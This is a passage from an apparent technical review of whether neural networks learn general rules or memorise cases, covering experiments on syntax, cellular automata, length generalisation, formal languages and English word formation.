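where w* is a fixed list of weights that the learner never sees. The remaining examples are "facts", whose labels come from coin flips. The learner does not know which examples are facts. After training, the researchers measure how often it applies the rule wrongly to new inputs, and how often it gets the label of a training fact wrong.

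Half of the random labels agree with the rule by chance, so if 10% of the training labels are random (ε = 10%), only about 5% contradict it. A learner that follows the rule perfectly and memorises nothing will be wrong on half of the facts, so only an error below 50% on the facts shows that a learner has stored some of them. Studies of noisy data usually treat storing such labels as a fault, but Farné and colleagues count it as half of the task.

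One study found that a learner with many more parameters than it needs for a rule can both learn the rule and memorise facts. The difficulty is in setting the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that discourages a network from fitting every detail of its data. A stronger penalty can improve performance on the rule but make the network forget facts. For some kinds of learner, the penalty that works best for the rule also allows perfect recall of the facts, but for many others it does not.

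The theory covers simple learners, such as linear classifiers and kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. In an experiment with images, the conflict between learning the rule and memorising the facts was much weaker in deeper networks that learned their own representations. None of this work involved language models or sequences, but it does show that a network's ability to reproduce training examples is not evidence that it lacks the rule. In a game or grammar without exceptions, researchers therefore have to test for the rule directly.

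### Two rules for forming a question

The standard test for separating a rule from a surface pattern uses the English yes-no question. McCoy and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in 2018 and developed it further in 2020. English forms such a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. A learner could move the first auxiliary in the sentence (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule). Qin and colleagues give these examples:

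| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

In the second statement, the clause "who doesn't sing" is part of the subject, so its auxiliary has to stay in place. The training data contain only questions like the first, where both rules give the same result. The final test uses only statements like the second. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on this test and one that follows the linear rule scores zero, although both score 100% on new questions of the first kind. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) applies the same design to five tasks.

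Early results suggested that a network's architecture determined which rule it learned. As Qin and colleagues recount, McCoy and colleagues found in 2020 that networks with a built-in tree structure consistently learned the hierarchical rule, and other researchers then concluded that transformers prefer the linear one. In 2023, Murty and colleagues showed that those transformers had not been trained for long enough. With more training, they could switch to the hierarchical rule well after their accuracy on familiar kinds of question had stopped improving. Murty and colleagues called this switch structural grokking. Unlike ordinary grokking, it replaces one general rule with another, so the change does not show up in tests on familiar kinds of question. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* found that the training task also matters, because models learned the hierarchical rule only when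 trained to predict the text itself.

Qin and colleagues then changed the data and kept the network the same. They trained a transformer with six layers and a 72-word vocabulary 50 times on each data set, each time from a different random start. The transformer had to turn some statements into questions and copy others unchanged. The copied statements could contain a clause inside the subject (centre embedding), as in the second example, but they did not show how to turn such a sentence into a question.

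All 50 models failed to learn the hierarchical rule when they had no centre-embedded statements to copy, but most models learned it when every copied statement was centre-embedded. Both groups had trained on the same questions and scored 100% on new questions of the kind they had seen in training.

Qin and colleagues explain the difference by the information the model needs to predict each word. When no clause separates a noun from its verb, the last word or two are usually enough to choose between "do" and "does". In a centre-embedded sentence, other nouns and verbs come between the two, so the model has to track which verb belongs to which noun. It can use the same information to find the main auxiliary, so its choice of rule for questions came from sentences that were not questions.

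The experimenters repeated this with a second task, in which the models changed verbs from past to present tense. After "my zebra behind the peacocks", the linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun and gives "smile", while the hierarchical rule makes it agree with the subject, "zebra", and gives "smiles". When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than chance on such tests. Raising the share to as much as 50% led most of them to learn the hierarchical rule.

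When the training data mixed sentence types, chance had more influence on which rule a model learned. Some models trained on the same mixture settled on the hierarchical rule, others settled on the linear rule, and others kept switching between partial versions of both. The models whose behaviour became stable scored near either 0% or 100% on the final test, so their average score would describe hardly any of them. Qin and colleagues suggest that structural grokking happens because sentences that favour different rules compete during training, which makes a late switch possible. When the data strongly favoured one rule, models learned it without a gradual transition.

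The number of different sentence structures also mattered. Qin and colleagues kept the number of copied statements at 50,000, all of them centre-embedded, but varied how many distinct grammatical structures they contained:

- With fewer than five structures, the models applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and failed on others.
- With about five to 20, training was unstable.
- With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the hierarchical rule for unseen structures as well.

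A model in the first group has learned a list of cases but can handle new words within each one, so a test that changes only the words would make its knowledge look general. Variety pushed the models towards some general rule, but the mix of sentence types determined which one. When 99% of the copied statements had no centre embedding, adding variety to the remaining 1% made models settle reliably on the linear rule rather than the hierarchical one.

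These are small models trained on artificial sentences, and Qin and colleagues warn that larger models with more varied tasks may behave differently.

### Withholding one case of a rule

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Andy Gray tested whether a transformer can work out a case whose answer it was never given. He used cellular automata, rows of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and change together according to a fixed rule. In the simplest one, a cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. It becomes 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and 0 otherwise. The three cells give eight cases, from 000 to 111.

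Suppose 111 is the withheld case. The correct answer is 1, because 111 has an odd number of 1s. But the most similar cases, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a learner that guesses from similar cases will be wrong. Gray proved that a range of standard similarity-based methods fail in this way, whichever of the eight cases is withheld.

The model still receives indirect evidence. Training works as follows:

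1. The model predicts the next row, but the training signal ignores every cell whose neighbourhood shows the withheld case.
2. The model receives its own predicted probabilities as the new row and predicts the row after that, for four rows in total.
3. If it gave an ignored cell the wrong value, cells near it in later rows will probably be wrong too. Training does penalise those errors, unless the cells also show the withheld case.

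Gray ran this on the simple rule and on a more complex one, called Rule D, where a cell's next value depends on five cells and there are 32 cases:

| Experiment | Runs that learned the withheld cases |
|---|---|
| Simple rule, one of 8 cases withheld, 50 passes through the data | 8 of 80 |
| Simple rule, only cases that had failed at first, 220 passes | 47 of 60 |
| Rule D, 8 of 32 cases withheld | 10 of 10 |
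| Rule D, predictions rounded to 0 or 1 before the next step | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D, only one row predicted | 0 of 10 |

With the simple rule, accuracy on the withheld case stayed near zero until the model was right about 85% of the time on the other cases, and then rose sharply. Below that level, the model's other mistakes probably hid the errors caused by the missing case. Gray found that the outputs of two fully successful models matched the exact odd-or-even calculation. He concludes that transformers are not limited to predicting from similarity, but he presents this only as proof of what is possible and leaves open what large language models do.

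That conclusion is justified, but the paper's title implies more. The models saw the other cases of the rule, along with the consequences of the missing one. A separate program could deduce the missing answers with certainty from two successive rows, so only one solution fit the data. When the model predicted a single row, the data no longer contained those consequences, and its accuracy on Rule D's withheld cases was 63.1%, compared with 62.5% for always giving their most common answer. Nothing in a single row determines what the missing cases should be, so this failure is not exactly a mistake. The experiment shows that a transformer can infer a hidden case from its effects, but it leaves open whether one will extend a rule to a case whose consequences were absent from the training data.

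Models of games usually train without this kind of signal. At each move they receive the real game so far, not their own earlier predictions, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect the next one. Gray's second experiment is closer to ordinary training. A small transformer received a worked calculation that applied two unnamed operations in a row, such as "exclusive or" followed by "or", to whole numbers. It had to identify the operations, apply them to a new number and write out the steps.

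The seven operations formed 49 ordered pairs, and Gray left one pair out of training at a time, though both of its operations still appeared in other pairs. On four pairs he analysed in detail, the model's average accuracy ranged from 28% to 73%, while the methods based on similarity reached at most 18%. Without the intermediate steps written out, the model's accuracy fell to between 6% and 33%. The transformer had learned something it could transfer to an unfamiliar pair, but it did so unreliably, since a system that had learned the operations and could combine them freely would have scored 100%.

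## Strings longer than, or unlike, any seen in training

Othello's fixed board makes it hard to distinguish a general rule from a complete list of cases. But strings can be any length, so no finite list can cover every case of a rule such as "an even number of 1s". Researchers therefore train networks on short strings and test them on longer ones. They call it length generalisation when a network still answers correctly on the longer strings.

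Longer strings are a clean test of whether a model has learned a rule, because the rule stays the same at any length. But unfamiliar position numbers can also cause failures, as they may have in the chess models that broke down after move 150.

### Networks with different kinds of memory

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. They ordered the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1956 classification of languages by the kind of rules that generate them. Each level corresponds to a machine with a certain kind of memory. A finite automaton is enough for regular languages. Context-free languages also need a stack, a pile of symbols where the machine can reach only the top one. Context-sensitive languages need a tape, on which the machine can reach every symbol.

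They compared transformers with recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a vector that they carry forward. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory that allows it to count. Two further designs gave a plain recurrent network a stack or a tape. All the networks trained on inputs of up to 40 tokens and then faced inputs of 41 to 500. They had to answer without seeing any of their own earlier output. The scores are the percentage of correct answer tokens in the best run:

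| Task | Memory required | Chance | Recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | Finite states | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Simple modular arithmetic | Finite states | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24.2 |
| Reversing a string | Stack | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Duplicating a string | Tape | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
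| Sorting symbols | Tape | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

The recurrent designs mostly match the hierarchy. The activations of a plain recurrent network trained on parity look like the states of an automaton. They form four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the latest token.

Transformers do not fit the hierarchy. They fail at parity, which a two-state automaton can solve, but succeed at sorting, which is supposed to need a tape. They score 52% on parity, the same as a network that was always right up to length 58 and guessed after that, so they generalise very little, if at all.

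Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers fail on longer inputs because the position encodings take unfamiliar values. On a string-reversal task, a transformer's first-layer activations at length 50 resembled those at length 40, but at length 150 they were completely different. Later experiments showed that transformers also fail at parity when training has covered every position number, so unfamiliar encodings explain only part of the failure.

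### Why majority is easier than parity

Suppose a string contains n bits, k of which are 1s. If an attention head gives every bit equal weight, its output is the average, k/n. Changing one bit moves this average by 1/n.

In the majority task, a network must decide whether more than half of the bits in a string are 1s, so it only has to compare their average with 1/2, whatever the string's length. A network that has learned this comparison on short strings can use it on longer ones, although close cases become harder to distinguish because the averages on either side of 1/2 get closer together as strings get longer.

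The average of a string's bits does not determine its parity. A 50-bit string with one 1 and a 100-bit string with two 1s both average 0.02, but the first has an odd number of 1s and the second an even number. Even among strings of a single length n, parity switches each time the average moves by 1/n, so it switches n times between all 0s and all 1s. If a network was trained on 50-bit strings, its output would have to switch twice as many times, at different averages, for 100-bit strings.

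The network could avoid the first problem by using the length to recover k from the average. It would still have to work out whether k is even, and training contains no examples of the larger counts that occur in longer strings.

### Tasks with short programs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks transformers can still do when inputs are longer than those in training. It started from RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer layer can do. RASP programs have no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The paper defined a restricted version, RASP-L, that uses only small whole numbers and allows few operations on positions. A RASP-L program can check which of two positions comes first or step to a neighbouring one, but it cannot halve a position to find the middle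 of a string.

According to their conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer, with the same parameters throughout, can perform the task at every length.
2. A simple RASP-L program can perform the task.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

Counting from one number to another meets all three. Given 2 and 5, the network must produce 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. A program can read the latest number, end if it matches the target, and otherwise add one. These steps are the same however long the sequence is. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers counted almost perfectly to length 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks did not generalise at all, presumably because stopping after a fixed number of tokens then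 fitted the data equally well.

Zhou and colleagues also found that transformers generalised well when sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying a string in which no symbol repeats. To copy such a string, a network can find the current symbol in the original and output whatever follows it. This method fails if the string contains only two different symbols, because each occurs many times and the network has to keep track of its exact position. Transformers did not generalise when copying these strings. On parity and ordinary addition, they did no better than chance on inputs five or more tokens longer than those in training.

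In these experiments, training shifted the examples to random places in the context, so the networks were trained on all the position numbers used in the tests. Unfamiliar positions therefore cannot explain why the networks failed at parity.

Another experiment kept the length fixed and tested a kind of string not seen in training. A transformer had to decide whether all 20 bits in a string were 1s, but in training the last five bits were always 1s, so it could have learned to check only the first 15. When Zhou and colleagues put a 0 among the last five, the transformer still answered correctly every time. They explain this by program length. Searching the whole string for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, while ignoring the last five bits takes more code. A rival theory, which measures simplicity by the degree of a polynomial, predicts that the transformer will ignore those bits.

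Zhou and colleagues used the programs only to predict behaviour, and did not claim that trained networks contain them. The conjecture was also informal. They could show that a task was easy by writing a short program for it, but they could not prove that other tasks had no short program.

### Counting programs

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with C-RASP, a precisely defined programming language. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition; add, subtract and compare counts; and combine conditions with "and" and "not". It can use position only to refer to nearby tokens, such as the previous one, and to regular patterns, such as every second position.

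For example, Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP can recognise balanced brackets of one type. A program could do it like this:

1. At each position, let O be the number of opening brackets so far and C the number of closing ones.
2. Mark the position as an error if C is greater than O.
3. Let E be the number of errors so far.
4. At the end of the string, accept it if O equals C and E is zero.

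This works for strings of any length and nesting depth, unlike the tables of recent tokens and the three-state automaton for brackets nested at most two deep. Majority can be computed with a single comparison of two counts, but no C-RASP program computes parity.

Huang and colleagues also use a counting argument to show which tasks are impossible for transformers that use position in this limited way. If an input of 2N tokens is cut in half, everything such a transformer can use from the first half fits into a few totals, which take a number of bits proportional to log N to write down. But if the task is to copy an arbitrary string of N bits, the first half could be any of 2^N strings, too many for each to produce different totals. The same reasoning applies to nested brackets of two types, where the first half could be any sequence of N opening brackets and the second half has to close them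 in reverse order.

They then prove that an idealised learner generalises on every task that has a C-RASP program. The learner considers only transformers that answer correctly on all inputs up to length n/2, and picks one that is close to the simplest by a certain measure. Once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n. This works because the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. When the training inputs are long enough to reveal a mistake in every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

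Real training uses samples instead of every possible input, and does not search for the simplest network. To test whether the prediction still held, Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens from 17 regular languages. They had C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proofs that none existed for the other four. On strings of 101 to 150 tokens, where the network had to get every prediction in a string right, the transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. The researchers had chosen the training settings partly by performance on strings of up to 100 tokens, but this helped performance on all the languages alike.

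In one of the four languages, strings consist of a, b and e, and a string is valid if its last symbol other than e is b. A finite automaton only has to remember the latest a or b. A transformer has to find that symbol however many e's follow it, and it cannot tell from counts alone which symbol came last. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses this result to explain why transformers make occasional, persistent errors on a similar memory task called FlipFlop. In chess, the contents of a square likewise depend on the latest move that affected it, which may have been long ago. This may contribute to chess models' errors in very long games, though nobody seems to have tested it.

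Newer experiments support the prediction at greater lengths. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers on strings of up to 200 tokens from regular languages and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages with a C-RASP program and fell steadily with length for the others, consistently across random starts. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension called C\*-RASP, with similar guarantees when the vocabulary grows as well as the length.

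According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no general procedure can calculate how long the training strings need to be for every C-RASP program. For a version of C-RASP with limited numerical precision, the required length can grow exponentially. Real transformers often generalise from short strings, so these worst cases are a poor guide to typical ones. The paper obtains a much better, polynomial bound by measuring strings after compression, which shortens repeated stretches.

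### Shortcuts to automata

Transformers can learn parity almost perfectly on strings of the lengths seen in training, but they fail on longer ones. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) explains how a network with few layers can simulate an automaton that reads a hundred tokens one at a time.

The idea is to treat each token as a function from states to states. Take a corridor with three places, numbered 1 to 3. L means "move left if possible" and R means "move right if possible". L sends places 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 1 and 2, which we can write as (1, 1, 2). R is (2, 3, 3). A network can combine neighbouring tokens without knowing where the walker started. For the sequence L R L L, it needs two rounds:

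| Round | Stretch | Result from starting places 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L then R | (2, 2, 3) |
| 1 | L then L | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | All four tokens | (1, 1, 1) |

The walker ends in place 1 from any starting point. The two stretches in the first round don't depend on each other, so one layer can handle both at the same time. Each further layer can double the length of the stretches, so seven layers are enough for 100 tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton in this way, and that the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. They call any method that uses far fewer layers than tokens a shortcut.

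For many automata, even a constant number of layers is enough. Liu and colleagues build on a 1965 theorem of Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks an automaton into simple parts, much as a whole number breaks into primes. If the only parts are counters that wrap around, as in parity, and memories that tokens can reset, the number of layers depends on the number of states but not on the length of the string. Two layers are enough for a corridor with any number of places.

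A constant number of layers is probably not enough for all automata. One likely exception is tracking five cups as somebody shuffles them in arbitrary ways, because the shuffles do not break down into counters and resettable memories. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can track such shuffles at every length unless two classes of computational problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same, and most researchers believe they differ. This limit applies as length grows without bound, so it does not prevent a network from tracking Othello, where games end within 60 moves.

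Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 tokens from 19 tasks. The training target was the state after each token. The best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences for every finite automaton, including one that tracks shuffles of five objects. Training was unstable, and many runs did worse. When the targets showed only part of the state, as moves do in a game, the best networks still reached at least 99.6% on the five tasks tested. When training left out most of the states entirely, transformers sometimes failed where LSTMs succeeded.

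Shortcuts can be exact at the training length and still fail on unusual inputs. Liu and colleagues describe a likely shortcut for parity in which attention counts the 1s and a feed-forward network converts the count to odd or even. The first step is general, but the second is in effect a list with an entry for every count. In 100 random bits, the number of 1s is nearly always between 35 and 65, so training would almost never include a string with 80. In tests, accuracy depended on the number of 1s and fell as their share moved away from one half.

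Longer strings have both larger counts and unfamiliar positions. Liu and colleagues tried to separate these causes by randomly shifting positions during training or by leaving out position encodings. Both changes improved accuracy on longer strings, but neither made it perfect. This counts against the claim in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* that failures of length generalisation come from position encodings and sequence structure rather than a computational limit. For parity, at least, the missing counts and the lack of a C-RASP program point to a difficulty with the computation.

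### Writing out the steps

A network can avoid the shortcut by writing down the state as it goes. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so it only has to compute one step at a time. For parity, each step combines the latest written state with the next bit, and this operation is the same at every position in the string.

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to write such steps. They put a different letter before each bit so that the network could keep its place. For the bits 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, labelled a to e, the network would write "+ c − d +", where + means an even number of 1s so far and − means an odd number. It starts at +, writes c for the first 1 and switches to −, then writes d for the second 1 and switches back to +. All the networks trained on up to 40 bits solved strings of 50 bits perfectly, whereas networks trained without written steps did not generalise at all.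 Liu and colleagues also obtained perfect accuracy on longer strings by combining written steps with a bias towards recent tokens.

The steps have to suit the network. Zhou and colleagues gave transformers a plausible series of steps for finding the most common symbol, but the steps required a longer program than the task itself. The transformers trained more slowly and gave fewer correct final answers than they did without any steps.

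How well networks generalise to longer addition problems depends on both the format and the training data. With labelled digits, networks that wrote the answer starting from the last digit generalised to 50-digit sums, even when a carry ran through the whole number. Networks that started from the first digit had to work out all the carries in advance, and failed on these sums. They succeeded after Zhou and colleagues made long and short carries equally common in the training data.

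Recurrent networks already work one step at a time. The LSTMs in Liu and colleagues' tests stayed perfect on longer strings, and Delétang and colleagues found the same on parity. Recurrent networks are slower, because reading T tokens takes T steps in a row, while a transformer can process all the tokens at once during training. Looped transformers are a compromise that repeats the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) trained such networks to use more repetitions on harder inputs. They generalised to longer inputs better than the alternatives tested, on tasks including parity, copying and addition. Since the number of repetitions can grow with the input, the limits on fixed-depth networks no longer apply.

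The failure Delétang and colleagues reported for parity still holds for ordinary transformers that have to answer immediately, but not for transformers that can write down intermediate results or repeat their layers.

### Prompts that break one of two rules

The term "rule extrapolation", which Mészáros and colleagues applied to chess models, comes from earlier experiments with artificial languages. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained networks on six languages, each combining two rules. In one language, every string has as many a's as b's, and all the a's come first. They then gave the networks prompts such as "bbaab", which already breaks the rule about order. The network can still obey the other rule by adding an a.

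The table shows how often the completed strings followed the rule that the prompt had not broken. Mamba is a recent design that, like recurrent networks, carries a state forward. Chance means picking every token at random.

| Language | Rule tested | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer | Transformer, legal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with b, even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% | 39% |
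| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% | 16% |
| a's, then as many b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% | 100% |
| Two types of bracket, nested | Square brackets match and nest | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% | 97% |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% | 100% |
| Two types of bracket, may cross | Square brackets match | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% | 100% |

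These figures are favourable, because the researchers report the best accuracy that each network reached and count only strings that it finished. The first two languages, which both require parity, provide little evidence about how transformers extrapolate, because they did no better than chance there even on legal prompts. The transformers' average prediction error on these languages was nevertheless close to that of the LSTMs, so that measure would not have revealed the problem.

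The results for brackets look strongest but are also the easiest to explain. The illegal prompts start with a closing round bracket, followed by an opening square bracket and a correctly matched sequence. A network could handle the square brackets correctly by ignoring the first symbol and treating the rest as an ordinary prompt. With a's and b's, the misplaced letters change the totals, so the network cannot ignore them. The transformers' 66% on that language is therefore better evidence that a network can apply one rule separately from the other.

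It is less clear that a network ought to behave this way, since legal strings do not determine how to continue an illegal one. In a small pilot experiment, Mészáros and colleagues asked people to complete prompts like these after seeing three examples. The participants did better than chance, but on the a's and b's they kept the numbers equal less often than the transformers did. The researchers propose that an ideal learner should consider every explanation that fits the training data and give more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer can do this calculation exactly, but the proposal suggests that networks learn simpler rules first. A transformer trained on the a's and b's did first favour strings with the letters in the right order, and only later those with equal numbers of each.

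The ability to generalise to longer strings seems to be separate from the ability to keep obeying one rule when another rule has been broken. The language of equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, in that order, has a C-RASP program, so the theory predicts that transformers can handle longer legal strings. After an illegal prompt, however, they kept the three numbers equal only 19% of the time. This may be because a network never has to compare all three numbers on legal strings. It can match the b's to the a's and then the c's to the b's, which works perfectly as long as the letters arrive in order.

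## The grammar of natural languages

A researcher can check whether any chess move is legal because the rules are written down, but nobody has a complete list of the rules of English. Speakers disagree about some sentences, many patterns have exceptions, and linguists dispute whether a speaker's knowledge consists of rules at all. This makes it harder to say what a language model would have to learn and to tell whether it has learned it.

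### Minimal pairs

Researchers often test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one feature that makes one of them ungrammatical:

- The label on the bottles is torn.
- The label on the bottles are torn.

The model passes if it gives the first sentence the higher probability. The two sentences are identical up to the verb, so the result depends mainly on whether the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The label on the bottles".

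A model could pass for several reasons. It may have a rule that the verb agrees with the main noun of the subject, here "label". It may favour "is", which is more common than "are" in English text. Or it may have stored similar sentences, such as "The price of the tickets is too high". If the test also included "The labels on the bottle are torn", a model that always favours "is" would fail, but a model with enough stored examples could still get both sentences right.

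Models now do well on these tests. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, write that language models seem to have largely mastered grammaticality. They also show how much the result can depend on scoring. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues scored models against fixed labels of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and reported poor performance. Hu and colleagues later found a strong positive correlation between the probabilities that models gave to sentences and the human judgements from the same study. People judge acceptability by degree, even for example sentences from linguistics textbooks, so a fixed label can misrepresent their judgements as well as the model's.

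### Unlikely sentences and rare constructions

The probability a language model gives a sentence measures how likely the sentence is, which is different from whether it is grammatical. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but meaningless, and a model may well give it a lower probability than an ordinary sentence with a grammatical mistake. Leivada and colleagues conclude in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) that probability is a poor guide to grammaticality.

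Minimal pairs reduce this problem because both sentences are about equally strange. Researchers can also make use of the strangeness by testing whether a model assigns a higher probability to "sleep" than to "sleeps" after "The colourless ideas near the bottle". The model has probably never encountered these words together, so it can't rely on how often they co-occur, but it could still rely on similarity to sentences with the same structure.

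Rare constructions test whether a model needs many examples of a pattern to learn it. Weissweiler and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed every instance of one rare construction from a model's training data. The model still learned something about the construction, apparently from related ones. A simple list of stored instances cannot explain this result, but either a general rule or similarity to related constructions could.

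Models have more trouble with the meaning of some constructions. In "so heavy that it fell", the weight caused the fall, but in "so happy that she won", the happiness didn't cause the win, and in "so certain that it rained", the certainty didn't cause the rain. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that models failed to distinguish what these sentences imply. A model can therefore produce a construction correctly without having learned everything a speaker knows about it.

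### Nouns in -ity and -ness

Invented words can test whether a model has learned a rule, because it cannot have memorised their forms. This is called a wug test, after a made-up animal in a study of children's plurals. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* applies such a test to language models and finds that their accuracy depends more on how many people speak a language than on how complex its grammar is. This suggests that the amount of available text matters more than the difficulty of the rule.

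In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) used invented words to test whether language models generalise by rules or by analogy. They pointed out that both make the same predictions when a pattern is completely regular, so correct subject-verb agreement is no evidence for rules. They therefore chose a less regular pattern, the use of -ity or -ness to turn English adjectives into nouns. Adjectives ending in -able usually take -ity ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"), but those in -ive and -ous vary.

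Their main subject was GPT-J, a language model whose training text is public. They trained two much simpler programs on the relevant word pairs from that text:

- The Minimal Generalization Learner infers rules, such as "after -tive, add -ity", and gives each a score for reliability. It applies the most reliable rule that fits the new word.
- The Generalized Context Model keeps all the examples. It compares a new word with them and chooses the ending whose examples are more similar overall.

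They trained two versions of each program, one that counted each word once and one that counted every occurrence, so that common words had more influence. They then gave GPT-J and the programs 50 invented adjectives of each kind, such as "tegornable" and "cormasive". The table shows how often each program chose the same ending as GPT-J, averaged over 12 ways of prompting it.

| Adjective ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, each word once | Analogy, every occurrence |
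|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The programs differ on the invented adjective "pepulative". The rule for -tive gives "pepulativity". Real adjectives ending in -lative also form more nouns with -ity (88) than with -ness (27). But one close neighbour, "manipulativeness", occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". The analogy program that counts every occurrence therefore produces "pepulativeness", as does GPT-J.

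For the variable endings, the analogy program matched GPT-J better than the rule program did, but only when it counted every occurrence of a word. When it counted each word once, it did worse than either version of the rule program. When both programs counted every occurrence, the analogy program's lead for -ive was not statistically significant. Even the best program disagreed with GPT-J on about three words in ten, compared with five for guessing.

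Hofmann and colleagues then asked whether GPT-J uses rules for the regular endings and analogy for the others. They took real nouns for which only one form appears in the training text and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that form to the missing one. The preference was stronger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for nouns that occurred at most ten times. This held for all ten adjective endings they tested, including the most regular. They argue that a rule would produce "selfishness" without storing it, so the word's frequency should not matter. They conclude that GPT-J does not use a rule for any of the endings.

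That conclusion is too strong. Training rewards a model for giving common words a high probability, so we would expect a frequency effect for familiar nouns even in a model that forms new ones by rule. The learners that Farné and colleagues studied could store individual facts and learn a rule at the same time. Hofmann and colleagues also found that frequency mattered most for the adjective endings where -ity and -ness compete most. Analogy predicts this pattern, but a combination of stored words and rules of varying reliability might also produce it.

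Twenty-two English speakers chose between the two endings for each invented word. The analogy program that counted each word once matched their majority choices best, at 76% for words ending in -ive and 64% for those ending in -ous. GPT-J matched them 63% and 50% of the time, and GPT-4, released in 2023, only 44% and 40%, which is no better than guessing. People seem to generalise from how many different words follow a pattern, whereas these models are more influenced by how often particular words occur. People also find a rare word like "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts. Hofmann and colleagues found no sign that recognisable parts raise the probability GPT-J gives to a rare word.

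### Whether grammar consists of rules

Weissweiler and colleagues cite a survey of 79 researchers in language technology. In it, 87% thought that language models were not good enough at building the meaning of a sentence from its parts, and 39% thought that doing so required explicit symbolic rules. Weissweiler and colleagues use "rule" in a strict sense, to mean a general pattern with variables, such as "adjective + noun", that applies to every member of a category regardless of how common or familiar it is.

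They argue that natural languages don't work this way. If "tell him the answer" came from a general rule, "explain him the problem" would be equally acceptable. "Calmer" and "quicker" are words, but "benter" isn't, although "bent" is also a short adjective. A green card isn't just a card that is green, and green tea is closer to yellow than green.

They propose replacing rules with constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function. A construction can be a word, an idiom or a pattern with open slots. Speakers use the pattern "X is the new Y" to create new sentences, but its slots accept only some words. "50 is the new 40" makes sense, while "103 is the new 101" doesn't. A slot can also change the meaning of the words that fill it, so "three rest stops ago" turns rest stops into a measure of time. In their view, a language has hundreds of thousands of constructions, and speakers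 are sensitive to how frequent and how similar these constructions are.

If this is right, some apparent failures of language models are not failures. For example, the proofs that transformers cannot handle every context-free language would have no bearing on whether they can learn English, because English would not be a context-free language.

Defenders of rules can accept nearly all of these examples. They have long held that speakers memorise idioms and irregular words, and they expect exceptions in word formation. Their best evidence comes from syntax. English speakers form a yes-no question by moving the auxiliary of the main clause to the front, wherever it stands in the sentence and however rare the nouns and verbs are. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) holds that all human languages, and only human languages, are built from the hierarchical phrases that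 such rules refer to.

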